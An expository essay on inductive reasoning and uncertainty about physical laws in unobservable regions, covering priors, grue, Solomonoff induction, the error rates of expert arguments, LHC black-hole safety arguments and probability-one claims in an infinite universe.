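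Enough evidence can make a law probable even if its prior probability is low. If the prior is 1%, 99 conforming tests raise the law's probability to about a half, and if it is one in a million, about a million tests do so. But no number of tests can raise a prior of exactly zero, which is what Laplace's assumption about $p$ amounts to.

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published an equivalent formula in a paper he submitted in November 1931. Etz and Wagenmakers quote two beliefs that Haldane thought deserved a positive prior: that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1. Within weeks, Harold Urey and colleagues found deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an atomic weight of about 2.01, which makes up roughly one hydrogen atom in 6,400.

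Chemists had weighed hydrogen in bulk rather than atom by atom, so it is hard to say what $n$ should have been. Still, the episode draws attention to the formula's assumption that every rate of exceptions is equally likely. On that assumption, any exceptions are probably common, so a run of tests without one quickly counts against them. Wagenmakers and colleagues also give a version for rarer exceptions, in which $n$ conforming tests multiply the odds on the law by $n/\alpha + 1$. A larger $\alpha$ means that exceptions, if there are any, are likely to be rarer. For someone who expects them in about one case in a million, $\alpha$ is about a million, and a million successful tests only double the odds. The sceptic who started at 1% would end at about 2%.

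### Where evidence stops helping

Exceptions that happen only where nobody has looked are the limiting case. "The law holds everywhere" and "the law holds everywhere we have looked, but fails somewhere else" both give probability 1 to everything anyone has seen. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the data:

$$\frac{P(\text{everywhere} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{only where we have looked} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{everywhere})}{P(\text{only where we have looked})} \times \frac{1}{1}.$$

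The odds therefore do not change. Broad also observed that any number of hypotheses can make the same predictions within a region of space but different predictions outside it, and that no experiment inside the region can decide between them.

The sceptic's figure of 0.9999 assumed that any exceptions to the law are scattered among the cases people can test. Suppose the sceptic instead assigns a probability of 0.01 to the law, 0.001 to a failure confined to places where nobody has looked, and the remaining 0.989 to scattered exceptions. A million successful tests almost rule out scattered exceptions and leave the other two possibilities in their original ratio of ten to one. The law's probability rises to only about 0.91, and further tests in the same places can never raise it above 10/11.

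The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this difficulty famous in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Yet the two claims imply different colors for emeralds that nobody examines before that date. A similar example uses place instead of date. Every process anyone has tested is "conserving*", which means that it either is within 45 billion light years of Earth and conserves energy, or is farther away and creates energy.

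Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as artificial just because its definition includes a date, since whether a word needs a date in its definition depends on which words one starts with. "Bleen" means the reverse of "grue", blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", because a green thing is grue if examined before the date and bleen if not. Goodman concluded that people rightly generalize with words like "green" because those words have a long record of successful use, but that record gives no independent reason to trust them for new cases.

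The philosopher of science John Norton (2009) argues in *Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes* that grue poses a new problem only if someone rewrites the whole of science in grue-like terms, and that the rewritten science may then describe the same facts in another notation. That may well be right about colours, but it is less reassuring about "conserving*", because whether a perpetual motion machine runs in the remote galaxy doesn't depend on notation.

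### A boundary at an unknown distance

Someone who claims that a law holds only where we have looked has to move the boundary each time a survey reaches farther, and the earlier versions of the claim were all wrong. If the hypothesis instead names a distance in advance, observations beyond that distance could prove it wrong.

Suppose, then, that a law might change at some distance $D$ from Earth, the same in every direction, and that nobody knows $D$. (There is little reason to put Earth at the centre, but it keeps the sums simple.) Let $q$ be the prior probability that there is no such boundary, and let $S(d)$ be the prior probability that the boundary, if it exists, lies farther away than $d$. Observing that the law holds out to $d$ removes every nearer boundary and leaves the farther ones alone:

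$$P(\text{no boundary} \mid \text{law holds out to } d) = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,S(d)}.$$

This has the same form as the Wrinch and Jeffreys result, with $S(d)$ in place of $1/(n+1)$. New observations help here only if they reach a greater distance, because repeating an observation at a distance already covered rules out no more boundaries.

How much it helps depends on how quickly $S(d)$ falls. The table assumes a 50% prior probability that there is no boundary and compares two priors for the distance to a boundary if there is one. The first gives equal probability to each tenfold range of distance, from 1 to 10 light years, from 10 to 100 and so on up to a trillion. The second gives a probability of $1/d$ that the boundary is more than $d$ light years away, which favours near boundaries.

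| Distance out to which the law holds | No boundary, if each tenfold range is equally likely | No boundary, if $S(d) = 1/d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 52% | 91% |
| 100,000 light years | 63% | 99.999% |
| 10 billion light years | 86% | 99.99999999% |

These percentages depend on the prior as well as on how far out a law has been checked. After observations out to 10 billion light years, the chance that a boundary lies between us and the galaxy 100 billion light years away is about 7% with equal weights, but about 1 in 11 billion with the other prior.

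No probability distribution over the unknown distance to a boundary is neutral. Equal weights on every tenfold range out to infinity would add up to more than 1, so the weights must eventually shrink, and somebody has to decide how fast. Norton makes this point in *The Material Theory of Induction* about an idealized particle that could start to move at any time, where the physics favours no time over another. Any probability distribution over the times must tail off at some rate, and choosing that rate adds an assumption that the physics does not supply.

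### Why exceptions might deserve a low prior

In the second part of his argument in *The Relation between Induction and Probability*, Broad (1920) looked for the additional proposition about nature that induction seems to need. For a universal law, the missing premise is that local exceptions are improbable before there is any evidence. People have defended that premise by appeal to simplicity, to particular facts about the world and to explanation.

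Simplicity is the most popular ground, and Jeffreys held that simpler laws have higher prior probability. This does not follow from logic alone. Broad allowed that a longer list of assumptions tends to be less likely to be true throughout, but he found no general rule. For example, three independent assumptions with a 90% chance each have a 73% chance of all being true, while two with a 50% chance each have only a 25% chance. The principle also does not apply to exceptions. "It holds both here and there" and "it holds here but fails there" make equally many claims, so a preference between them needs another basis.

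Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, makes the preference exact. Each hypothesis becomes a computer program that generates the observations, and a program of $\ell$ bits gets a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so every additional bit halves the weight. A program for a law with an exception must also specify what happens instead and where. Suppose specifying what happens takes 20 bits. Picking out one galaxy from a trillion takes another 40, since $2^{40}$ is about a trillion. The law with the exception then has about $2^{-60}$ times the weight of the plain law, or about 1 part in $10^{18}$.

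That is the weight for one named galaxy. The exception could be in any of a trillion galaxies, and adding up their weights cancels the 40 bits. The chance of an exception in some galaxy is then about $2^{-20}$, or one in a million, compared with the plain law. Simplicity therefore supports the claim about a particular remote galaxy much more strongly than it supports the law.

A boundary takes fewer bits to describe than a galaxy. Distance doubles about 35 times between 1 light year and the edge of the observable universe, so 6 bits are enough to name any doubling on a list of 64. With 20 bits for the new behaviour, a boundary takes 26 bits, which gives it a weight of about 1 part in 67 million. A distant boundary on this list takes no more bits than a nearby one, so Solomonoff's weights look more like the slow column of the table than the fast one. The low weight of a distant change in the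 laws therefore has to come mostly from the bits needed to describe the new behaviour.

All these figures depend on the programming language, because program length does. In a language with a short built-in command for "conserving*", the plain law might need the longer program. Solomonoff's defenders point to a theorem that limits this dependence. Any general-purpose machine can run a translator for any other, so program lengths on two machines differ by at most the length of the longer translator, however long the programs are. But a translator of 1,000 bits can change a weight by a factor of $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$. Accumulating data outweigh a fixed factor like that for anything people can keep observing. But no data ever arrive from a galaxy outside every horizon, so the factor keeps its full effect on claims about that galaxy.

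Carnap's logic has the same weakness. Carnap objected that Laplace's rule gives any property a starting probability of one half, which is contradictory because an unseen ball cannot have a one-half chance each of being red, blue and green. In Carnap's own system, the starting probability depends on how much of the language's range of possibilities a property covers. This avoids the contradiction but makes the answer depend on which basic properties the language has words for. Most people would call a language with "conserving*" as a basic term perverse, and it probably is, but that judgement is another form of the preference for uniform laws, so it cannot also be an argument for that preference.

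Norton rejects the search for a universal principle of this kind. In Norton's "material theory of induction", facts about a subject justify the inductions people make in it. One sample of pure bismuth that melts at 271 °C is good evidence about all bismuth, because samples of an element have the same kind of atoms, but one lump of wax is poor evidence about wax, because many different mixtures are called wax. The rule of succession did so badly with the sunrise because it used the number of mornings and ignored a fact of this kind, the rotation of the Earth. Against the alternatives, Norton argues that "What has always been so will always be so" is false without qualification, that nobody has a clear rule for what counts as simple, and that a Bayesian calculation is no more secure than the principles that set its priors.

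On this view, a low prior on exceptions would need a fact to back it. One candidate is that every electron anyone has measured has the same charge and mass, and a theory on which all electrons are excitations of one field explains why. But physicists learned those facts by induction too, from observations in one region, and extending them past every horizon assumes that matter out there is like matter here, which is the claim in question. The material theory works well for bismuth because chemists can draw on a wider science that is already secure, but there is no wider science to support a claim about the whole universe.

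Norton concedes much of this. The same paper accepts that the simplest inductive inferences can assure us that electric charge will continue to be conserved. But Norton finds no facts that would license inductions about the overall structure of spacetime, and writes that "the ground crumbles around our feet". Yet it is hard to see why conservation of charge beyond every horizon should be any easier to license. Norton calls the case for rejecting certain strange but undetectable spacetimes irresistible, and still cannot say what justifies it.

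Defenders of inference to the best explanation, including Armstrong, argue that laws best explain the regularities we observe. If energy conservation were not a law, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that every test has conformed to it. Laplace reasoned similarly about letters on a table that spell "Constantinople". With a 26-letter alphabet, a random row of 14 letters has about 1 chance in $6 \times 10^{19}$ of spelling that word, the same as for any other particular sequence. We still conclude that somebody arranged the letters, because a person is far more likely than chance to produce a word people use.

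The argument is powerful against chance and scattered exceptions, and is much the same one that takes the Wrinch and Jeffreys sceptic from 1% to 99.99%. It is weak against a local exception. If the law holds out to 60 billion light years and fails beyond, it still explains every test anyone has made, and no coincidence remains. A defender can reply that the boundary would need explaining, since nothing in known physics would put one there. That is a fair reason to prefer the universal law, but mainly because the universal law has one fewer unexplained feature, which is again a judgement of simplicity. The true explanation may also be one nobody has thought of, in which case even the best available explanation is false.

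## How much the possibility of unknown physics should lower confidence

Even the best available argument about a remote galaxy could be wrong if the true theory is one nobody has thought of. This argument from humility can be made precise without guessing what the new physics is, though people often make it loosely. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) bases it on the fact that experts' arguments sometimes contain mistakes.

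### The chance that an argument is sound

Suppose a team of experts calculates that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Strictly, they have calculated the chance of a catastrophe if their argument is sound. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the claim that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

The team's figure is only $P(X \mid A)$. In the example that Ord and colleagues work through, the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, a catastrophe remains unlikely, again with a chance of one in a thousand. So

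$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}.$$

That is about one in a million, a thousand times the team's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The answer would be almost the same if the team had called the catastrophe impossible. The claim that no perpetual motion machine runs in the remote galaxy is similar to that second case, because the machine has probability zero if the argument from energy conservation is sound.

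Flaws in research and calculations are fairly common. Journals in a large biomedical database retract about 6 papers in 100,000, but Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the size of a dose wrong about 1 or 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues think it is reasonable to guess that risk analysts make one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

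The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. A 1999 analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator in New York State, put the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument for that figure. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the 2 in a billion limit.

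To find where an argument might fail, Ord and colleagues divide it into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and calculations. If $T$, $M$ and $C'$ mean that these three are good enough for the purpose, then

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C'),$$

provided that calculation errors are independent of the rest. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 shows how a model can fail when the theory is sound. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out reactions involving lithium-7, which made up much of the fuel.

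The argument against the machine uses almost no modelling or calculation, so nearly all the doubt about it is doubt about the theory. Retraction rates and dosing errors are a poor guide to that doubt. A mistake in a paper can survive because few people check it, whereas a great many people using different equipment have tested conservation of energy. The error rates are good evidence against taking a one in a billion figure from a single paper at face value, but they don't show that one in a thousand well-tested laws is false.

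Ord and colleagues apply their argument to itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should accept the team's figure as it stands, the risk in the example is about $0.9 \times 10^{-9} + 0.1 \times 10^{-6}$, or one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the team's figure.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The essayist Scott Alexander distinguishes confidence inside an argument from confidence outside it. In one of his examples, a statistical model gives a candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election, which is the confidence inside the argument. Someone who knows how often election models go wrong should have much lower confidence in the result, and this is the confidence outside the argument.

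A natural way to judge the outside figure is to imagine making many equally strong claims and ask how many would be wrong. Someone who is 99.99% sure of each claim should make about one mistake in 10,000 independent claims. In a passage that de Blanc (2008) quotes in *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could be this accurate even with claims like "53 is a prime number", if each claim needed a new method of checking.

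To verify that 53 is prime, one only needs to divide it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, because any larger prime factor would have to be paired with a smaller one. If one calculation in a thousand contains a slip, the chance of a slip in the four divisions is about 0.4%. A slip need not lead to the wrong answer, but people do make mistakes with problems this simple. For example, 51 looks just as prime as 53, but it is 3 × 17. But people have been checking tables of primes for centuries, so a reader who consults one is relying on far more than four divisions. The right outside confidence therefore depends on which other claims one counts as similar, and there is often no obvious answer.

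Yudkowsky argues that nobody should assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Converting probabilities to odds, $P/(1-P)$, and taking logarithms gives a scale on which equal distances represent equal amounts of evidence. In decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds), a probability of 0.9999 is at about 40 and 0.99999 is at about 50. Going from the first to the second takes evidence that is about ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Probability 1 is infinitely far along the scale, so no finite amount of evidence can raise a probability to 1.

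Bayes' rule gives another reason not to assign a law probability 1. If $P(L) = 1$, then $P(L \mid E) = 1$ for any evidence $E$ with positive prior probability. Someone this certain of energy conservation would have to blame the instruments every time a machine appeared to create energy, even if it happened every day. Cromwell's rule is statisticians' advice to avoid such priors except for logical truths. It is named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

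Yudkowsky makes no exception even for arithmetic, and critics object that probability theory doesn't work without probabilities of 0 and 1. The probabilities of "a machine runs there" and "no machine runs there" must add up to 1, and the probability that both are true must be 0. In a continuous case like the dart, every exact point has probability 0. Yudkowsky accepts that mathematicians would need new proofs of some standard theorems. The critics are right about the mathematics, but the argument about evidence concerns people. A theory of probability can assign 1 to "53 is prime" because it describes a reasoner who never makes mistakes in logic, while a person who has just done the division can remain slightly unsure.

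The difference between Cromwell's rule and Yudkowsky's stricter one matters little for claims about distant regions. The claim that energy is conserved everywhere is not a logical truth, so under both rules its probability should be below 1.

### The most that humility can take away

How far below 1 is another matter. Suppose a law $L$ has probability $1-u$, where $u$ stands for all the doubt about it, including any from undiscovered physics. Suppose also that $L$ entails a claim $C$, so that $P(C \mid L) = 1$. Then

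$$P(C) = (1-u) + u\,P(C \mid \text{not } L).$$

The last probability lies between 0 and 1, so

$$1-u \;\le\; P(C) \;\le\; 1.$$

Allowing for unknown physics can therefore lower the claim's probability by at most $u$. A small $u$ makes the claim less than certain, but not doubtful. If there is also a chance $e$ that we are wrong to think the law entails the claim, the lower limit on the claim's probability becomes $1-u-e$. For a 30-step argument, $e$ may well be larger than $u$, but here it is very small.

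An obvious objection is that $u$ is not small, because physicists have no agreed theory that unites quantum mechanics with gravity, and most expect some future theory to replace the present ones. If $L$ meant "current physics is complete and exactly right", $u$ would be close to 1 and the limit would be useless.

The claim about the machine doesn't need so strong a premise, though. Ord and colleagues distinguish a correct theory from an adequate one, which predicts what matters in a given case to the precision required. Newton's mechanics is incorrect but adequate for many purposes, though not for predicting how electrons behave in atoms. The relevant probability here is that local energy conservation is inadequate, meaning that it fails badly enough to power a machine. The inequality holds for any premise that entails the claim, so we can use the most probable one. If two different laws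 each rule the machine out, it can run only where both fail.

### When the argument proves too little

The lower limit is the worst case, because it assumes that the claim is false whenever the law is. Often the claim would still be true. For example, in the steady-state picture of the universe, about one new hydrogen atom appears in each cubic metre of space every billion years. If that were true and nothing offset the added energy, conservation of energy would be false. But a machine that gathered all the new matter in a cubic kilometre and turned it entirely into energy would get about 0.15 joules in a billion years, enough to lift an apple by 15 centimetres. The claim that no machine of any practical size runs there would be almost as safe as before.

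For an unknown mechanism to make the claim false, several more things must be true of it. It must act in that particular galaxy. It must create energy, since a mechanism that destroyed energy would make perpetual motion harder. And somebody or something there must exploit it. Suppose that, after all the evidence, $u$ is 1 in 1,000, that a failure of the law has an even chance of reaching that galaxy and an even chance of creating energy there, and that there is then a 1 in 10 chance of a machine. These figures are only for illustration, but they show how the conditions multiply:

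$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{40{,}000}.$$

The mechanism must also have left no trace in our region, where experiments set tight limits on new forces. The 1 in 1,000 already includes this condition, because the evidence has ruled out most of the failures that would have shown up here. Multiplying by its probability again would make the claim look safer than it is.

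A thing can be possible and still deserve almost no weight. Some appeals to humility overlook this when they go straight from "for all we know, there is a field out there that supplies energy" to a substantial doubt. "For all we know" means only that nobody has ruled the field out, and a ticket holder can't rule out winning the lottery either. Ord and colleagues borrow Yudkowsky's point that nobody could run a lottery if people were unable to predict probabilities below one in a million correctly. But lottery organizers can check their figures against many draws, and nobody can do that for unobservable galaxies, so the comparison does not justify equally small figures for claims about those galaxies.

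The same doubt can apply to both sides of a question. Ord and colleagues consider whether dropping a pencil might destroy the world through some unknown effect. Nobody can prove that it won't, but not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the possibility gives no reason to do either. Similarly, undiscovered physics might make it easier or harder for life to start, so someone who puts the chance of life in a remote galaxy at 50% should keep that estimate unless they have some idea which is more likely.

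Estimates close to 0 or 1 are different, because they can move much further in one direction than in the other. If the known laws give something a one in a billion chance, almost any alternative would make it more likely. So the possibility of unknown physics does count against near-certainty about the machine. But it gives little support to any particular rival claim, such as that a certain kind of field powers machines in that galaxy. That claim is also a theory about unobserved physics, and it is much less well tested than energy conservation. Any probability taken away from energy conservation is spread over a huge range of alternatives, most of which have no particular implications for machines.

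### When it is decisive

The possibility of unknown physics matters most when a theory gives extreme odds. The machine that lifts an apple with the heat of warm water has a chance of about 1 in $10^{10^{20}}$ of working, if statistical mechanics is right and the molecules start in an ordinary arrangement. The chance that physicists have misunderstood something about entropy, or that somebody has made a mistake in the exponent, is vastly larger, so that figure is not a reasonable estimate of the chance that such a machine works in a distant galaxy. A careful person might still be more than 99.9% sure that no such machine works there, but that confidence would depend almost entirely on how reliable the theory is.

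High stakes are the other reason to worry about small doubts. An extra one in a million chance of killing a billion people is an expected loss of a thousand lives, whereas the same chance of a house fire is hardly worth discussing. Moderate probabilities usually need no correction even when the stakes are high. If the sponsor of Yudkowsky's colony ship gives it a 3% chance of founding a thriving settlement, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the laws of physics fail on the way and destroy the ship lowers this to 2.997%.

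There is also more reason for humility when many claims depend on one assumption. Someone could claim, for each of a million unobservable galaxies, that no machine creates energy there. All these claims depend on conservation of energy, so if that law is false, many of them may be false together. The number of claims is therefore no sign of how reliable they are.

A shared assumption also limits how much confidence a second argument can add. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 1,000,000. But if both rely on an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both are flawed is at least 1 in 10,000, and more arguments that rely on it can't lower that minimum.

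### Theories nobody has formulated

The hardest number to estimate is $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, the probability of the event if the argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea of its value. Part of the difficulty is that the possibility of an unsound argument includes the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the theories anyone has formulated is true. Unlike a definite theory, the catch-all makes no predictions about what experiments will find, because it covers every theory that nobody has yet written down.

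This causes trouble for Bayes' rule, which needs to know how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence. Suppose a theory and the catch-all start with equal probabilities, the theory predicts a measurement to ten digits, and the experiment agrees. Let $\ell$ be the probability of that result on the catch-all. The probability of the catch-all afterwards is

$$P(\text{catch-all} \mid \text{result}) = \frac{\ell}{1+\ell}.$$

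If the unformulated theories' predictions were spread evenly over all the possible ten-digit results, $\ell$ would be about $10^{-10}$ and the catch-all would have almost no probability left. But any serious successor to present physics would have to reproduce its successes, much as Einstein's theory of gravity gives nearly the same answers as Newton's for most planetary orbits. If most of the catch-all's probability belongs to theories like that, $\ell$ is close to 1 and the catch-all's probability stays near 50%. Nobody can calculate which of these cases is closer to the truth.

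Some Bayesians avoid the problem by comparing only theories that people have formulated, since the ratio of two such theories' probabilities doesn't involve the catch-all hypothesis that none of the formulated theories is true. This method works for choosing between Newton's and Einstein's theories, but near-certainty about a remote galaxy also requires knowing how confident to be that the better theory is true, which the ratio doesn't provide.

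The catch-all is less damaging to the claim about the machine than it looks. Suppose every formulated theory that anyone takes seriously conserves energy locally. Then the probability of the machine is at most

$$P(\text{energy conservation fails} \mid \text{catch-all}) \times P(\text{catch-all}).$$

Someone can be 90% sure of the catch-all hypothesis, that the true theory is one nobody has thought of, and still consider a perpetual motion machine very improbable, as long as they expect the new theory to conserve energy too. The history of failed theories gives some idea of whether to expect this, because it shows which parts of a theory its successors tend to keep. It can't provide an exact figure, so anyone who quotes one for the catch-all is making a judgement.

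### Limiting the unknown with distant stars

In a few cases, physicists can put limits on the effects of undiscovered physics without knowing what that physics is. The best-studied case is the safety of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator at the European laboratory CERN, near Geneva. Its design energy for proton collisions is 14 TeV. One TeV is a trillion electronvolts (eV), about a thousand times the energy in a proton's mass. One worry was that these collisions might produce microscopic black holes that would sink into the Earth and slowly consume it.

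The theoretical reply is that such black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. Most physicists are confident of this, but nobody has observed Hawking radiation from a black hole. An unknown mechanism might therefore prevent it, so a better reply would not assume that the black holes evaporate.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compares the LHC's collisions with those produced by cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. (The lead author is the particle physicist John Ellis, not the cosmologist George Ellis.) When a cosmic ray with an energy of $10^{17}$ eV or more hits a stationary proton, the collision is at least as energetic as the LHC's. About $5 \times 10^{-14}$ of these rays strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Over the Earth's whole surface and 4.5 billion years, that adds up to more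 than $3 \times 10^{22}$ collisions, compared with about $10^{17}$ planned for each of the LHC's two main detectors. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of roughly 100,000 LHC programmes, the Sun about a billion, and all the stars in the observable universe together about $10^{31}$.

This argument doesn't require knowing what the collisions produce, because if they produced anything that destroys stars, there would be fewer stars. But Ellis and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the simple version. In the LHC, two protons meet head-on, so a new particle could emerge slowly and stay in the Earth. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary proton, whatever it makes keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and might pass through the planet harmlessly.

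*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) looks for places where even stable, electrically neutral black holes would stop. Charged black holes are no problem, because ordinary electrical forces would stop them inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived. It is hard to construct a consistent theory in which black holes are both stable and neutral, but the paper assumes one.

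LHC black holes are possible only in speculative theories with extra dimensions of space, in which gravity becomes much stronger at short distances. How fast such a black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its normal strength. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth was consumed. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. White dwarfs are burnt-out stars that pack about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of these arguments applies whatever the distance is.

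*The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains that some white dwarfs are unsuitable, either because their strong magnetic fields make incoming cosmic rays lose the energy they need or because they are not dense enough to stop a black hole. Giddings and Mangano list eight that they consider suitable. One of them, WD1236-495, has 1.1 times the mass of the Sun, a weak magnetic field and an age of at least about a billion years.

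Giddings and Mangano also had to allow for not knowing what cosmic rays are made of. An iron nucleus shares its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, so each of its collisions has much less energy than that of a single proton with the same total energy. In 2008 the evidence seemed to favour protons, but they assumed the worst case for white dwarfs, in which every cosmic ray is an iron nucleus. Even then, a suitable white dwarf would stop more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years.

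That caution turned out to be justified. *Depth of Maximum of Air-Shower Profiles above 10^17.7 eV* (2026) reports 17 years of measurements at the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina, which are strong evidence against the old assumption that protons dominate at the highest energies. The average nucleus becomes heavier above about $10^{18.4}$ eV. This weakens the 2008 paper's second argument, based on neutron stars, which needed either light nuclei or a good supply of very energetic neutrinos. Heavy nuclei also produce fewer of these neutrinos as they travel through space. The white dwarf argument is unaffected because it did not rely on protons.

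The argument still depends on three assumptions. The first is that a collision's total energy, measured in the frame where the momenta cancel, determines what it can produce, so that a cosmic ray and a proton beam are equivalent. The second is that astronomers have the ages and magnetic fields of the white dwarfs about right. The third is that the same laws, known and unknown, apply near those stars as in Geneva. Anyone whose humility leads them to doubt the third assumption loses one of the best reasons for thinking the collider is safe. The method also requires observable stars, so we cannot use it to check the laws in a galaxy beyond every horizon.

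Evidence from other stars can also avoid a problem with evidence from the Earth. Ord and colleagues describe a flaw that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found in the safety case for RHIC in 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years. Observers can only ever find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the laws of physics are, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The same problem applies to a "vacuum bubble", a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path, because nobody could see one coming. White dwarfs avoid the problem in the black hole case, because we would still be here to notice if black holes had destroyed them.

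The argument does not automatically apply to a bigger collider. According to *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016), the astronomical evidence changes considerably for a proposed collider of 100 TeV. The energy a cosmic ray needs grows with the square of the collision energy, so a proton would need about $5 \times 10^{18}$ eV to match 100 TeV, and an iron nucleus would need 56 times as much, about $3 \times 10^{20}$ eV. The most energetic of the 58,453 events in the Auger data had $1.17 \times 10^{20}$ eV. In the worst case, where all the cosmic rays are iron, none of these events would match a 100 TeV collider, so a safety argument would require knowing how many lighter nuclei there are.

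Critics point out that the official reasons for thinking colliders are safe have kept changing. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) calls the physicists' assurances of 1999 substantially mistaken. It says that a 2003 CERN report then relied on Hawking radiation, and that a much more complicated argument followed in 2008. It also quotes John Ellis, who told a magazine that the outcome of the safety reviews was a "foregone conclusion". This is fair evidence that $P(\text{not } A)$ was not tiny, and that people who expect a particular answer may check it less carefully.

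Ord and colleagues calculate how unlikely an LHC disaster must be to keep the expected loss below 1,000 deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, its probability must be below $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They consider it too bold to assume it is that low without further argument.

Their demand for an argument is reasonable, but a flaw in a safety paper doesn't make an accelerator dangerous. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw in the RHIC case, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. For the LHC to be dangerous in the way people feared, gravity would have to be strong at the collider's energies, Hawking radiation would have to fail, and the black holes would have to lose their charge anyway. If someone gave these chances of 1 in 100, 1 in 100 and 1 in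 10, the chance of disaster would be about 1 in 100,000, well under 0.15%, even if the white dwarf argument were worthless. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, and a single unknown mechanism might cause more than one of them. It also leaves out dangers nobody has thought of, and the only evidence against those is the cosmic-ray record.

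## Claims that hold with probability one in an infinite universe

Most of the confident claims so far have been negative, such as that no machine in the remote galaxy creates energy. If the universe is infinite, some positive claims seem just as safe. For example, if life had any chance of arising as it did on Earth, then presumably it has arisen elsewhere too. Life somewhere else therefore looks certain, but we can't tell from this reasoning where it is, so life in the galaxy 100 billion light years away remains as uncertain as before.

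Suppose that space divides into $N$ regions of equal size, that some event has the same chance $p$ of happening in each, and that the regions are independent. The chance that it happens in none of them is $(1-p)^N$, so

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

Suppose an event has probability $p = 10^{-100}$ in each of $N = 10^{102}$ independent regions. When $p$ is this small, the chance that the event happens nowhere, $(1-p)^N$, is almost exactly $e^{-Np} = e^{-100}$, or about 4 in $10^{44}$. With $10^{100}$ regions the chance of at least one event is only about 63%, and with $10^{98}$ it is about 1%. If each region were as big as the observable universe, $10^{102}$ of them would fill a sphere about $5 \times 10^{44}$ light years in radius, which is still finite.

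For infinitely many regions, mathematicians use the second Borel–Cantelli lemma. If events are independent and their probabilities add up to infinity, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them occur. To see why, let $p_n$ be the chance in region $n$, and start counting at any region $m$. Because $1-x$ is never more than $e^{-x}$, the chance that the event happens in none of the regions from $m$ onwards is

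$$\prod_{n=m}^{\infty}(1-p_n) \;\le\; e^{-(p_m + p_{m+1} + \dots)} = 0.$$

This holds however large $m$ is, so the occurrences never stop.

If $p$ is the same everywhere and above zero, the sum is infinite. Universal laws matter because they help keep $p$ from shrinking with distance. If instead $p_n = 2^{-n}$, the chance halves from each region to the next, and the probabilities add up to 1. By the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, a finite sum means that the event almost certainly happens only finitely often. The chance that it happens anywhere is about 71%, nearly all of it from the first few regions. The regions beyond the tenth add less than 1 in 1,000.

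The result still holds if the chance per region declines slowly with distance. The chances $1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, \dots$ shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite. In ordinary space the number of regions at a distance $r$ grows as $r^2$, so the result would fail only if the chance per region fell faster than about $1/r^3$.

### Duplicate Earths

The cosmologist George Ellis and G. B. Brundrit applied this kind of reasoning to life in 1979. Soler Gil and Alfonseca (2013) set out the argument in *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space*. An infinite universe that is much the same everywhere contains infinitely many planets. DNA molecules cannot be arbitrarily long, so only finitely many kinds of DNA-based creature are possible. If each kind has a positive chance of arising, infinitely many copies of each exist. Ellis and Brundrit assumed that the chance is positive, reasoning that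 a slightly different average temperature or density would not have made life impossible.

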